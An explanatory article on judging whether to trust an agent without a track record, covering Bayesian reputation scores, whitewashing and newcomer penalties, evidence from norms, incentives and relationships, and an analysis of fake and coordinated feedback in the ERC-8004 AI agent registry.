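# Judging whether to trust an agent without a track record: evidence from social norms, incentives and relationships

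## What a trust assessment predicts and where past behaviour runs out

Trust assessment means estimating how likely another agent is to do something that one depends on. An agent can be a person, a firm or software that acts on someone's behalf. Computer scientists took up the problem when programs belonging to different organisations began to rely on one another with no person in between. *An Efficient and Versatile Approach to Trust and Reputation* (Teacy, Luck and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of a biologist who takes protein data from one institution, processes it with a program that runs at another, and stores the result on a public cloud service. The biologist controls none of these providers, and any of them might be slow or faulty, or might take the money and deliver nothing.

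In the literature, the truster is the agent that must decide whether to rely on another, and the trustee is the agent it may rely on. A truster usually predicts what a trustee will do from what it has done before. When that record is missing or too short, the truster has to consider the rules the trustee lives under, what the trustee stands to gain, and its ties to other agents. Understanding what a track record supplies and how it fails helps show what this other evidence has to supply.

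### Trust as a probability

Teacy (2006), in *Agent-Based Trust and Reputation in the Context of Inaccurate Information Sources*, defines trust as the truster's subjective probability that the trustee will perform a particular action. The truster holds this probability before it can observe the action, and the action must affect what the truster itself does. The definition is adapted from the sociologist Diego Gambetta's 1988 essay *Can We Trust Trust?* It gives a program something to calculate with, whereas in ordinary speech "trust" can mean a feeling, a habit or a moral attitude.

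Under this definition, trust applies to one action at a time. As Teacy remarks, we can trust someone to pick up a pen without trusting them to run the country. Trust is also subjective because it depends on the truster's evidence, so two trusters can assign different probabilities to the same trustee's action without either being mistaken. It ends when the outcome is known, as when a parent has watched a child brush its teeth and no longer needs to trust that the child did it.

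*Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) instead defines trust as a belief that the other party will keep its word, or return a favour, when it could get more by defecting. This definition assumes temptation, so it fits badly where the trustee has nothing to gain from failing but may fail anyway. According to *The Sociology of Trust* (Schilke, Reimann and Cook), sociologists have largely settled on defining trust as a willingness to make oneself vulnerable to another. That is closer to a decision than to a forecast, and the decision depends on the stakes as well as the probability p that the trustee will perform. Suppose that relying on the trustee brings a gain G if it performs and a loss L if it does not. A truster who cares only about the average result should rely on it when p × G is larger than (1 − p) × L. At p = 0.75, that holds as long as the loss is less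 than three times the gain, so the probability can be high enough to justify ordering a book but too low to justify handing over a bank password.

A single probability also combines two questions. Teacy writes of choosing a person who is "willing and able" to do the job, and a trustee can fall short on either count. A data-mining service may have good intentions but run on slow machines or use a poor algorithm, or it may be capable and decide to cheat. If the chance that a service is able to finish a job on time is 0.9, and the chance that it will choose to do so if able is 0.8, the truster should expect timely delivery with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The distinction becomes important when there is no track record, because most of the substitute evidence bears on only one factor. A large penalty for late delivery, for example, may raise the 0.8 a good deal but does not change the 0.9,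 at least in the short run.

### From a track record to a number

The simplest respectable way to turn a record into a probability is the Beta Reputation System (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002). It treats each interaction as a success or a failure and assumes that the agent has the same unknown chance of success, θ, every time.

Before any observation, the truster treats all values of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, a distribution written Beta(1,1). The truster then observes a sequence of s successes and f failures, which has probability θ^s × (1 − θ)^f for a given θ. The truster applies Bayes' rule by multiplying the starting distribution by this probability and rescaling, which gives Beta(1 + s, 1 + f). The mean of this new distribution, (1 + s) / (2 + s + f), is the truster's probability that the next interaction will succeed.

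With 8 successes and 2 failures, the distribution is Beta(9,3) and the estimated probability of success is 9/12 = 0.75. This is lower than the raw success rate of 0.8 because the flat starting distribution acts like one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which pull the estimate towards one half. Their effect shrinks as real observations are added.

| Successes | Failures | Distribution of θ | Trust (mean) | Standard deviation |
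|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Beta(1,1) | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 1 | 0 | Beta(2,1) | 0.67 | 0.24 |
| 8 | 2 | Beta(9,3) | 0.75 | 0.12 |
| 80 | 20 | Beta(81,21) | 0.79 | 0.04 |

The last column shows how uncertain the truster still is about θ, and the main effect of a short record is to increase that uncertainty. The 0.50 assigned to a complete stranger in the top row comes only from the flat starting distribution, so it is not evidence that the stranger keeps half its promises. Evidence about norms, incentives or relationships gives the truster a better reason to choose a different starting distribution.

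The method has limitations even when the record is long. A success-or-failure score cannot represent a parcel that arrives two days late. The method also assumes that θ is fixed, so a seller that behaves well on fifty small orders in order to steal the fifty-first, large one will have an excellent score at the moment of the theft. Teacy and colleagues make a similar assumption in their much more elaborate model, and they concede that real behaviour is likely to change with time. Finally, the score does not distinguish unwillingness from inability, so two failures out of ten count the same whether the trustee cheated twice or its server crashed twice.

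### Reports from other agents

In a large system, one customer may have dealt with a given provider only once or twice, so it helps to pool customers' experience. The part of a track record that comes from third parties is the trustee's reputation. In the Beta Reputation System, the truster adds the reported counts to its own. If the truster has seen 8 successes and 2 failures, and another customer reports 20 successes and no failures, the distribution becomes Beta(29,3) and the estimated probability of success rises from 0.75 to 29/32, or about 0.91.

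It matters that the other customer reports counts rather than only a success rate. A rate of 80% could be based on five interactions or five thousand, and from the rate alone the truster couldn't tell how much weight to give it.

But the sum is only as good as the reports, and the basic system treats them all as accurate. Teacy and colleagues give an extreme example in which a provider adds 1,000,000 invented successes about itself to a system with 100 true reports. This can push its estimate above 0.9999, even if half of the true reports were failures. Teacy points out that real reports can also be biased, because a competitor of the trustee has a reason to be harsh and a close colleague has a reason to flatter. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) reports that eBay users hesitated to leave bad feedback because they expected the same in return. It also describes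 a buyer who, after an accidental mix-up, got a cheque from the seller for more than the purchase price, together with a request not to post a negative comment.

An honest report can also mislead. The trustee may treat large customers better than small ones, or the reporter may give four stars where the truster would give five.

Researchers have built filters for unreliable reports. Some discard reports that differ sharply from the majority. Others compare each reporter's past statements with what the truster later observed, then weight that reporter's new statements accordingly or correct them for a consistent bias. These filters work reasonably well for established trustees. The majority filter fails for a newcomer, meaning a trustee no one in the system has any real experience of, because every report about a newcomer is invented, and a dozen invented reports that agree with each other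 will pass.

### Newcomers and cheap names

Every trustee starts without a record, because records take time to build. This would be a minor problem if it happened to each agent only at the start of a long career, but three things make it worse. Interactions may be so rare that a provider stays nearly unknown for years. A newly opened system has no records of anyone. And an agent on a network can often discard its record.

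In this last practice, called whitewashing, an agent with a bad record returns under a new identity. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a seller who supplies poor goods, leaves as soon as the buyers have paid, and rejoins unscathed. Friedman and Resnick cite a 1998 press report about a woman who won sympathy in an online eating-disorder group with an invented story. When the group found her out, she moved to other support groups, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, and started again. Whitewashing also undermines strategies that otherwise sustain cooperation. Feldman and Chuang found that tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other side's last move, is not stable against whitewashers unless a new identity costs enough.

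Friedman and Resnick model how a community should treat strangers when any of them might be an old offender. In each period, the system pairs players at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Both get 1 if they cooperate and 0 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. At the end of each period, a share α of the players leaves and the same number of new ones arrives, so a player stays for 1/α periods on average. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but no one can tell whether a new name belongs to a new player or to an existing one.

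With permanent names, cooperation is easy to sustain. Players defect against anyone who broke the rule in the previous period and cooperate with everybody else, and for moderate α no one gains by deviating. When players can change names freely, the same rule fails, because a player can defect, collect 2, and return under a new name in the next round, when others will cooperate with them as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after a single defection by anyone. That threat would work if nobody made mistakes, but in a large population somebody defects by accident nearly every period, and one accident would end cooperation for everyone.

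In the arrangement that survives, newcomers accept worse treatment at first. A newcomer cooperates with an established player, who defects some of the time, just often enough that nobody wants to start over as a newcomer. Real communities have similar practices. When people trade cards for the game Magic, the person without a reputation sends the card first and hopes the other trader will follow through. On eBay, a seller may wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, but ship at once to a familiar buyer.

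Full cooperation is worth 1 per player per period, and dues reduce that by an average of α/(2 − α), where α is the share of players who turn over each period. The loss is about 0.05 if a tenth of the players turn over and about 0.11 if a fifth do. Friedman and Resnick prove that a community whose members can easily take new names cannot do noticeably better, provided that α is below 0.3, errors are rare but present, and the population is large. Their proof first shows that an established name must be worth enough more than a new one, or people will defect and rename themselves. It then shows that the least wasteful way to create that difference is for veterans to exploit newcomers. Compared with mutual cooperation, a veteran who defects against a cooperating newcomer gains 1 and the newcomer loses 2, so their combined payoff falls by 1 and their individual payoffs differ by 3. If both defected,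 their combined payoff would fall by 2 and their individual payoffs would be equal.

This result is odd if you think of trust as a forecast, because the newcomers in the model cooperate. A veteran could correctly put the probability that a stranger will cooperate close to 1 and still be right to defect under the rules of the equilibrium. The bad treatment is a penalty for having a new name, and it gives no information about the people who bear it.

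The same confusion affects a blunter rule that Zacharia, Moukas and Maes proposed in 2000, which gives every new entrant the lowest possible rating. This removes the motive for whitewashing, since no record can be worse than a new one, but the rating is usually wrong as an estimate. Teacy and colleagues object that many new identities are likely to belong to honest newcomers, whom the rule penalises. Trusters lose too, because they turn away good providers. And if trusters only choose providers with high ratings, a newcomer at the bottom never gets the first job that would begin its record and allow the rating to be corrected. Teacy and colleagues think it more sensible to start from how newcomers or similar agents have behaved.

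Friedman and Resnick examine two ways to avoid mistreating strangers. One is to charge an entry fee for each name, which works if everyone values money equally. Suppose instead that a unit of money is worth one hundredth as much to the rich as to the poor, and that a tenth of players leave each period, so full cooperation is worth about 10 over an average stay. A single defection against a cooperator gains 1, so only a fee of about 100 will deter the rich, and no poor player will pay 100 to receive 10. The other way is for an intermediary to issue each person only one identifier per community. With the right cryptography, the intermediary doesn't need to learn which identifier belongs to whom. This scheme restores full cooperation in the model, but someone has to run it and verify people's identities when they join.

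### Evidence that does not depend on a record

A truster who faces a stranger can look at social norms, incentives and relationships instead of falling back on 0.50 or on blanket suspicion.

A social norm is a rule of behaviour that members of a group expect each other to follow, and they often disapprove of or punish those who break it. If the truster knows that the rule applies to the trustee and that members mostly obey it, the truster can expect the trustee to obey it too, even if they have never met.

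An incentive is what the trustee gains or loses by doing what the truster hopes, compared with its alternatives. A supplier that wants ten years of orders has a reason to deliver the first one properly, even if it has no track record.

A relationship is a lasting link between agents, such as dependence, competition, collaboration or shared ownership. A buyer who learns that its main rival owns an unknown supplier has some reason to be cautious before placing a first order.

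In their 2012 review of earlier work, Teacy and colleagues list social norms, incentives and relationships as sources of evidence, but then set them aside. They write that such evidence can play a significant role in some circumstances but "cannot be expected to be present in every domain", where a domain is a setting with its own participants, rules and available information. They call past behaviour "perhaps the most widely available performance indicator", which is why most trust models build on it.

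This remark comes from a literature review and is not backed by a survey of domains. It is also more careful than the version in Teacy's thesis six years earlier, which listed only norms and relationships and called past behaviour "perhaps the best indicator" of how trustworthy an agent would be. The later paper adds incentives to the list, citing two works from 2011, and replaces "best" with "most widely available". The new wording is easier to defend because it allows that, where a trustee's incentives are plain to see, they might predict better than ten past transactions. But a newcomer has no available record, a point stressed a few pages earlier in the same paper.

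Ramchurn and colleagues had already noted a further difficulty with this sort of evidence. Models that reason from other agents' motivations tend to assume that the truster already knows those motivations, but the truster has to learn them somehow.

In a 1986 sociological study of the American economy between 1840 and 1920, Lynne Zucker distinguished three ways trust develops. Process-based trust comes from past or expected exchange, and reputation is the standard example. Characteristics-based trust depends on who the other party is; Schilke and colleagues mention that family background, gender and national origin have received some attention. Institution-based trust depends on formal structures such as professional certification or regulation.

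The two lists only partly overlap. Zucker's process category covers the whole track record and, because it includes expected exchange, some of what the computer scientists call incentives. Institutions supply both norms and incentives, since a licensing board, for example, sets rules and can also end a career. Zucker's scheme has no separate category for relationships. The 2012 list of three omits personal characteristics, although Teacy and colleagues use them elsewhere to sort agents into groups. A software agent has no family background, so the nearest equivalents are the organisation it belongs to and the type of service it offers.

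*Interorganizational trust production contingent on product and performance uncertainty* (2017) examined when each of Zucker's forms of trust works, using survey data on 392 relationships between buying and selling firms. Process-based trust worked best where uncertainty about the product and its performance was high, and characteristic-based trust did relatively better where it was low. Uncertainty made no significant difference to institution-based trust. These firms already dealt with each other, so the results provide little direct evidence about strangers. But they suggest that the buyer of an unfamiliar product from an unfamiliar seller would benefit most from a shared history, which the two lack.

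## Checking which kinds of evidence a domain provides

Social norms, incentives and relationships can stand in for a track record only where the truster can find them. Teacy and colleagues warn that no one can count on them in every domain, but they don't offer a way to tell in advance. A truster can check a particular domain by asking three questions about each kind of evidence:

1. Does it exist in this domain?
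2. Can the truster learn it in time to decide?
3. Does it predict what trustees do, or help to tell one candidate from another?

Evidence may exist in a domain but be unavailable to the person who needs it. For example, the operator of an online marketplace may know from bank details that two shops belong to the same company. If the operator keeps this private, a buyer can't use it when comparing the shops.

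Evidence can also help predict how candidates will behave without helping to rank them. Suppose all five courier firms in a city observe a rule against opening parcels, and learning of the rule raises a customer's estimate of the probability that a parcel will arrive unopened from 0.6 to 0.8 for each firm. If the harm from an opened parcel is three times the benefit of a successful delivery, using a courier is worthwhile only when that probability is above 0.75. Learning of the rule therefore changes the customer's decision from keeping the parcel at home to sending it. But it doesn't help the customer choose between the firms, because the probability is 0.8 for all five.

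The same thing happens in *FIRE*, an early trust model for software agents (Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, 2004). The truster's owner can write rules about agents' roles. One sample rule rates any ordinary seller −0.2 for quality on a scale from −1 to 1, and gives this belief little weight (0.3). Another rates government sellers 0, with a weight of 0.9. These rules distinguish government sellers from ordinary ones, but give all ordinary sellers the same rating. The owner also has to supply the numbers, because Huynh and colleagues knew of no general method for calculating trust from a role.

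### What each kind of evidence requires

A norm needs a group that lasts long enough for its members to learn the rule and notice who breaks it. The truster must also know the rule and know that the trustee belongs to the group. Even a rule that everyone knows predicts very little if members have no reason to follow it, such as fear of losing their place in the group or a belief that the rule is right.

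To judge whether an incentive will work, the truster needs to know the trustee's alternatives as well as the reward. A translator who will receive 100 for an afternoon's work has a reason to turn up, unless another client has offered 150 for the same afternoon. The truster also needs to know how far ahead the trustee looks, since a firm that plans to close next month has no use for next year's orders. And the trustee must be able to respond to the incentive. A program that follows a fixed script will be late just as often whatever the penalty for lateness. The person or organisation that runs it might rewrite the script, but only if the penalty falls on them.

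*Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) illustrates how much a truster would need to know about an agent's incentives. In its model, an agent with a good reputation can keep working honestly, or it can take a share of the value that customers have entrusted to it and start again from a worse position. Honesty is more profitable if the future income at risk, plus the cost of getting back into business, is larger than what the agent can take, and a stranger will seldom know any of these amounts. An agent that would lose 50 in future income and spend 5 on its return has no reason to steal 40, but it does have a reason to steal 60. A better reputation increases both what the agent would lose and what it could take, because it attracts more future business and puts more of the customers' money within reach.

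Relationships can serve as evidence only if agents have stable identities. A fact about who owns an agent is useless if the truster can't tell which agent it concerns, and AI agents are harder to tell apart than firms. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) points out that there is no certain way to pick out one agent among thousands of structurally identical ones. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), an identity should link an agent's operator, service address, model or software version, authority to spend money, permitted tasks and evidence of past behaviour, because a name or a wallet address is not enough. Even with stable identities, somebody has to disclose the links between agents, or the truster has to infer them from traces such as a shared bank account.

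### Six domains compared

The table applies the check to six domains, with past behaviour in the last column for comparison. Most entries come from reasoning about how such domains usually work, so a particular marketplace or coalition could differ. Detailed measurements support only the bottom row.

| Domain | Norms | Incentives | Relationships | Past behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace with an operator | Present, the same for all sellers | Present | Mostly missing for buyers | Present, except for new sellers |
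| Anonymous file sharing | Missing in practice | Present, but unfavourable | Missing | Mostly missing |
| Cloud services | Present, much the same for all providers | Present, partly hidden | Present, partly public | Present |
| Short-lived emergency coalition | Missing, unless members bring them along | Mostly missing | Present | Missing |
| One company's team of AI agents | Present, the same for all | Missing | Present, the same for all | Present |
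| AI agents from different owners on the open web | Missing | Mostly missing | Undisclosed, sometimes inferable | Many records, few of them reliable |

In a marketplace with an operator, the operator creates most of the evidence. Gatta and colleagues note that such operators can suspend or exclude participants, keep transaction histories, and require verified payment details or business credentials. A seller therefore has something to lose that it can't easily replace. The main evidence buyers lack is information about relationships. The operator may know that one person runs six shops, but it has no general duty to tell customers.

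Anonymous file sharing is close to the opposite case. Users may all know that they ought to upload as well as download, but a user who can take a new name has little reason to comply. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that one participant in an open network can also create many identities to gain influence. Relationships are missing too, because users have no lasting identities. Systems for peer-to-peer networks, such as EigenTrust, combine users' ratings of each other into a network-wide score for each user, but a user who takes a new name leaves the old score behind. The incentives are easier to judge. Uploading uses bandwidth and, unless the system rewards it, earns the uploader nothing, so the truster should expect less from everyone.

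Cloud services provide some evidence of every kind. Providers have contracts to honour and customers to keep, and a large provider's ownership is often public. The evidence about incentives is the weakest. Teacy and colleagues note that it may not be in a provider's interest to reveal the quality of its service truthfully. A customer can read the price and the penalty clause but can't see how much the provider saves by running too many jobs on one machine.

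The emergency coalition might consist of a fire service, a charity and a mapping company that connect their software for two days after a flood. It will end before it can develop its own rules or punish anyone for breaking them, although the fire service's staff will still be subject to its internal discipline. The partners have no repeat business within the coalition to protect, and there is little time to find out what each would lose by failing. They also have no shared history. Outsiders may have dealt with them before, but Huynh and colleagues observe that the search for witnesses can take too long. The best remaining evidence is probably the known link between each piece of software and its parent organisation.

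Within one company's team of AI agents, the missing evidence is about incentives. The agents usually have no income or property and can't leave for another employer, so the truster can't list what each one stands to gain or lose. Training may have given them goals, but the truster can't learn those from a pay scale. The company's instructions work as norms, and its records show who runs what. But every agent has the same instructions and the same owner, so only the logs of their past work are likely to distinguish a good agent from a bad one.

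When AI agents from different owners meet on the open web, they lose most of what the company supplied. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) observes that we can't assume such agents share an identity provider, an audit mechanism, a reputation system or even a rule for rewarding good conduct. Without a common group, one agent can't safely assume that the other knows any particular norm. Incentives surely exist, because somebody pays to run each agent, but a truster that can't identify this person doesn't know their payoffs or how long they intend to stay. Developers have tried to fill these gaps with public registries, and one registry has now produced enough data to examine.

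### The ERC-8004 registry

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed *ERC-8004*, a standard for registering AI agents on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public records of transactions that many computers maintain together. They proposed it because an existing protocol that agents use to advertise skills and hand each other tasks worked within organisations and assumed that both sides trusted each other. The standard has an Identity Registry, which gives each agent a number and a pointer to a file describing it, a Reputation Registry for clients' feedback, and a Validation Registry for independent checks of agents' work.

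In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and feedback event on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the launch in early 2026 to 13 May 2026. The sample contains 173,473 agents and about 155,300 feedback records. They also retrieved the files behind these entries and looked for payments through x402, a protocol that lets software pay for services over the web. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three blockchains, so the strongest kind of evidence in the design was not yet available.

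| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Agents with any feedback | 5% | 5% | 56% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Feedback with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
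| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

A truster can learn little about most agents from the identity data. On Ethereum, 53% of agents have no pointer to a descriptive file. On BNB Smart Chain only 9% lack one, but few of the files there list a service. Even the small shares in the table may overstate how many agents have a live service, because the classification only requires the file to list one, although the study's abstract describes these services as live. The descriptions also do little to distinguish agents, since 77% of the 98,702 agents with a usable description share one of fifty texts.

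A more basic problem with the feedback is that the scores don't all measure the same thing. The registry accepts almost any number under any label. On Ethereum, reviewers who used the label "review" gave some marks out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 records above 100 are revenue figures. De Rossi's later collaborators on the standard left the labels open so that developers could record many kinds of measurement, but an average across different kinds has no clear meaning.

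That average is also easy to move. If an agent has n ratings with mean m, a single new rating of (n + 1) × t − n × m shifts the mean to any target t. The most-rated agent in the sample has 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would bring that mean to zero. Limiting each score to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still raise the mean by adding several ratings of 100. For example, an agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four ratings of 100 to reach 90. Xiong and colleagues ran this calculation on the agents in the sample and found that the median agent on each blockchain needed only one rating of 100 to reach 90. The median cost of posting a rating was 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains.

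The standard does warn against averaging everyone's feedback, and it relies on outside services to select credible reviewers. Xiong and colleagues reply that the reviewer-rating systems this requires have not yet appeared, and that the services would still have to work from the same raw feedback.

Most of that feedback has no visible connection to any work. In the 2025 draft, an agent that accepted a task would authorise the client to rate it. The deployed contracts accept a rating from any address except those of the agent's owner and authorised operators, and an owner can get around this exclusion by opening another wallet. Xiong and colleagues found that only 6.2% of reviewers on Base had ever made the type of payment that x402 uses, to anyone. Some of the others may have used a free service or paid another way, but a truster looking at the registry can't tell their honest reviews from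 invented ones.

To find coordinated reviewers, the researchers traced which account first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagged reviewers who shared a funder. A shared funder is suspicious but not conclusive, because an exchange or a sign-up service may fund many strangers' wallets. Some groups' behaviour is harder to explain innocently. On Base, one operator funded 80 wallets that each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the wallets made no transactions afterwards.

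Most agents have no score once the flagged reviews are removed. Among agents that still have some feedback, the flagged reviews had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain. A truster therefore can't correct the scores by subtracting the same number of points from every agent.

None of these tests measured how well the agents did their jobs, so they don't directly show that high scorers perform no better than low scorers. The closest evidence comes from 159 agents with feedback on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Their scores on the two blockchains were essentially uncorrelated (0.05), although reviewers on each may have been scoring different qualities. Unreliable scores matter more as the sums grow. *AgentValve* (2026) notes that a buyer that bases a payment decision directly on such a score may put an arbitrarily large amount at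 risk, because nothing in the reputation system caps the loss.

The registry does provide some evidence about relationships, though nobody set out to disclose it. For example, a truster could use the funding traces to discount praise from wallets that share a funder with the agent's owner. Ownership is harder to interpret because some large holders only hand out identities. One account on Base, associated with the platform Nookplot, received 6,975 identities and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses. So although 1% of wallets on Ethereum hold 58.5% of the agents, this may not mean that a few operators run thousands of agents each.

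*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also provides weak evidence about incentives. It reports 11.64 million x402 payments on Base over 30 days, worth about $639,000 in total and spread over 84,314 sellers. That is under $8 per seller on average, and some of the sellers may not be registered agents. If the typical agent earns about this much, the future income attached to its name is too small to deter much misconduct.

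### Where past behaviour fails too

Teacy and colleagues call past behaviour perhaps the most widely available kind of evidence, but a domain can have many records and little evidence, as ERC-8004 does. About 34,500 of its 173,473 registered agents have any feedback. After Xiong and colleagues remove the flagged reviews, roughly 6,000 agents, or 3.5% of those registered, still have feedback, and nearly all of their remaining reviews are unsupported by a payment or a task.

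Other data on the same standard are consistent with this. *From Agent Identity to Agent Economy* (Mafrur and Khusumanegara, 2026) reports that, of the first 10,000 agents on Ethereum, 628 had feedback and 67 listed a service. A single client had written 66% of all the feedback. By 3 August 2026, Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 identities and 527,270 feedback records across 26 networks. That is an average of 1.4 records per agent, but Base had about ten per agent and BNB Smart Chain had one for every twenty agents. Their source gives fewer agents on Ethereum in August than Xiong and colleagues found in May, so we can't use the two sets of counts to measure how fast the registry grew.

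A trustee can sometimes supply the missing record itself. In FIRE, an agent asks its clients for signed ratings after each job and shows them to the next client, so an agent on its first job has no ratings to show. Huynh and colleagues argue that this works in most circumstances, because an agent needs only a few past jobs and the truster doesn't have to search for witnesses. They also expect a rational agent to show only its best ratings, so the truster should treat them as an optimistic estimate.

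Even a genuine record may describe an agent's previous owner or model. An ERC-8004 identity is a token that its owner can sell, and feedback is attached to the identity number, so a buyer can acquire a good history with the token. An operator can also replace the model behind an agent while keeping the name. The old ratings then describe a model the agent no longer uses, which is one reason to include the model version in an agent's identity.

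Past behaviour is readily available in three of the six domains in the table: marketplaces, cloud services and company teams. Norms are present in the same three, and past behaviour is not clearly more common than the alternatives overall. Six chosen examples can't show what is true of domains in general, but they suggest that the better argument for using past behaviour is that it varies between candidates, as the logs do in a company's team of AI agents.

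The reason a record is missing affects what can replace it. If a supplier is new, the truster may still know its owner, its contract and the rules of its trade. If the record is missing because names are easy to replace, the other evidence tends to be missing too, because no one can trace the trustee's relationships, punish it for breaking a norm, or count on it to protect its reputation. In that case the truster may need something that the trustee can't abandon along with its name, such as a deposit or a credential from an issuer that knows who it is.

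## Using social norms to predict an agent's behaviour

A buyer orders a lamp from a shop that no one they know has used, and wonders whether the shop would take it back after ten days. The buyer has no record of this shop but knows something about how shops generally behave. If retailers in the country usually accept returns within fourteen days, this one probably will too. People make this inference so often that they can easily overlook how many conditions it depends on.

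### From a rule to a probability

The buyer first has to identify the rule that shops follow in practice, which may be more or less generous than the one posted by the till. Then they have to check that the rule covers their purchase, since a returns rule for shops may not extend to lamps made to order or to a private seller clearing out an attic. Third, they have to estimate whether this seller knows and accepts the rule. A seller who opened last week in another country may never have heard of it, and one who has may think it unfair. Finally, the buyer has to estimate how often sellers who know and accept the rule comply with it, since some will run out of money or lose the parcel.

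Let k be the probability that the rule covers the case and that the seller knows and accepts it. Let c be the probability of a refund if all of this is true, and b the probability of a refund if it isn't. The overall probability of a refund is then

k × c + (1 − k) × b.

With k = 0.8, c = 0.95 and b = 0.3, this comes to 0.76 + 0.06 = 0.82. The second term accounts for some sellers giving refunds even without a rule, out of kindness or to keep a customer.

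A buyer who has a compliance figure should check which sellers it covers. Suppose a consumer group finds that 82% of all shops in the country give refunds. That figure already includes shops that don't know or don't accept the rule, so a buyer who multiplied it by the probability that this seller knows and accepts the rule would count the same doubt twice. The buyer can use 0.82 as the probability of a refund unless they know of something that sets this seller apart.

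### Terms that a contract leaves out

A program needs precise instructions for finding the norm and checking that it applies. *Devising a Trust Model for Multi-Agent Interactions Using Confidence and Reputation* (Ramchurn, Jennings and colleagues, 2004) gives such instructions for software agents that make contracts with each other. In this model, a contract is a list of issues, such as price or delivery time, with an agreed value for each. A norm is a rule of the form "if these issues have these values, expect that issue to have that value". Social rules apply to every agent, group rules apply to the members of one group, and institutional rules apply to anyone who trades through a particular institution, such as an electronic marketplace.

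Suppose a company buys an internet line under a contract with only two terms, a price of £100 and a service quality of 8, which is high. Companies in the buyer's group assume that a line at this price and quality includes full protection against denial-of-service attacks, in which an attacker floods a connection with traffic until it stops working. The buyer's program checks that the contract's price and quality match this rule's conditions, then adds a third term, protection = 10. Ramchurn and colleagues call the result the expanded contract.

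The provider's program likewise expands the contract using the rules of its own group. If that group has no rule about protection, the provider's expanded contract still has two terms, so the two sides expect different things from the same signed document.

When the line arrives without protection, the provider may have been unable to supply it, unwilling to supply it, or unaware that anyone expected it. An honest and competent provider can easily fail for the last reason, so the buyer could not have predicted the failure from evidence of the provider's good character. Ramchurn and colleagues give the smaller example of a buyer who expects gift wrapping because it is normal in their country, but receives a plain cardboard box from a seller in another.

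The model handles institutional rules differently. If an institution always enforces a rule and makes the offender pay a penalty equal to the other side's loss, the model sets the buyer's risk on that issue to zero, even if the provider's record suggests it would break the rule. The model also ignores past contracts in which an institution guaranteed the provider's good conduct, so the provider doesn't earn trust for doing what it had to do.

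It makes sense to ignore good conduct that was forced. But the risk is zero only because Ramchurn and colleagues measure trust by the largest loss the buyer should expect, and a fully compensated buyer loses nothing. If trust is the probability that the provider will perform, compensating the buyer doesn't itself raise it, although the provider may perform better to avoid the penalty. Full compensation may satisfy a shop that lost £40 in an outage, but a hospital might still mind that the service failed.

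Other institutional rules prevent the failure itself. In *Trust in multi-agent systems*, Ramchurn and colleagues give the example of an English auction, where the auctioneer can't tamper with the bids because bidders announce them publicly. A rule like this does make good conduct more likely.

When no institution guarantees a term, the buyer can use the norm to determine what would count as performance, but not how likely performance is. The model estimates that likelihood from past dealings and other agents' reports. Ramchurn and colleagues accept that when nobody has dealt with the other agent before, the truster "can only take a guess".

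The buyer can use the model to decide which terms to put in writing. If the buyer's trust in the terms on the "if" side of a rule is no higher than a threshold, the buyer should openly negotiate the term the rule predicts. Suppose the buyer's trust is 0.8 for the price and 0.4 for the service quality, the two matter equally, and the threshold is 0.7. The average is 0.6, so the buyer should ask for the attack protection in writing. A newcomer therefore faces long negotiations at first and shorter ones as others come to trust it. Ramchurn and colleagues did not test the model and left simulations to future work.

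### What people expect of each other

Whether a person follows a rule depends a good deal on what they think other people do. Bicchieri, Vallier and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Poverty's Roots within US Communities*, use a definition of social norms that the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri developed in earlier books. It has four conditions:

1. People know that the rule applies in the situation.
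2. They expect most people in their reference network, meaning the people whose conduct and opinions matter to them, to follow it. This is an empirical expectation.
3. They expect most of those people to think that one should follow the rule, and to disapprove of anyone who doesn't. This is a normative expectation.
4. They prefer to follow the rule if they hold both expectations.

Because of the fourth condition, people can suddenly stop following a norm. A shopkeeper who gives refunds because of a norm in Bicchieri's sense may stop within a week of learning that neighbouring shops have stopped, whereas one who thinks refunds are a moral duty would continue. Even a buyer who had carefully studied the first shopkeeper's character would be surprised, because that character hasn't changed.

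A truster should therefore ask whether the trustee thinks others comply with the norm, and whether it thinks they would disapprove if it broke the norm. The truster can't observe these beliefs directly but can often see what the trustee sees. If every shop in a street has a "no refunds" sign, a shopkeeper there has probably noticed that the others don't give refunds.

The two expectations can differ, so Bicchieri and colleagues studied them separately. They surveyed 6,118 people in the United States in January 2024, about two thirds of whom had incomes below twice the official poverty level. Respondents read about a person like themselves who had just moved to a new community. In one set of stories, either many or few people there dropped out of high school, and either many or few approved of dropping out. Each respondent read one of the four combinations and estimated how likely the newcomer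 was to drop out.

Both the behaviour and the approval of others affected respondents' predictions about whether an imaginary person would drop out. In predictions about applying for welfare, others' approval tended to matter more than how many people applied. A truster who only counts how many people do something may therefore miss more important evidence. However, the respondents' predictions could be wrong about what a real person would do.

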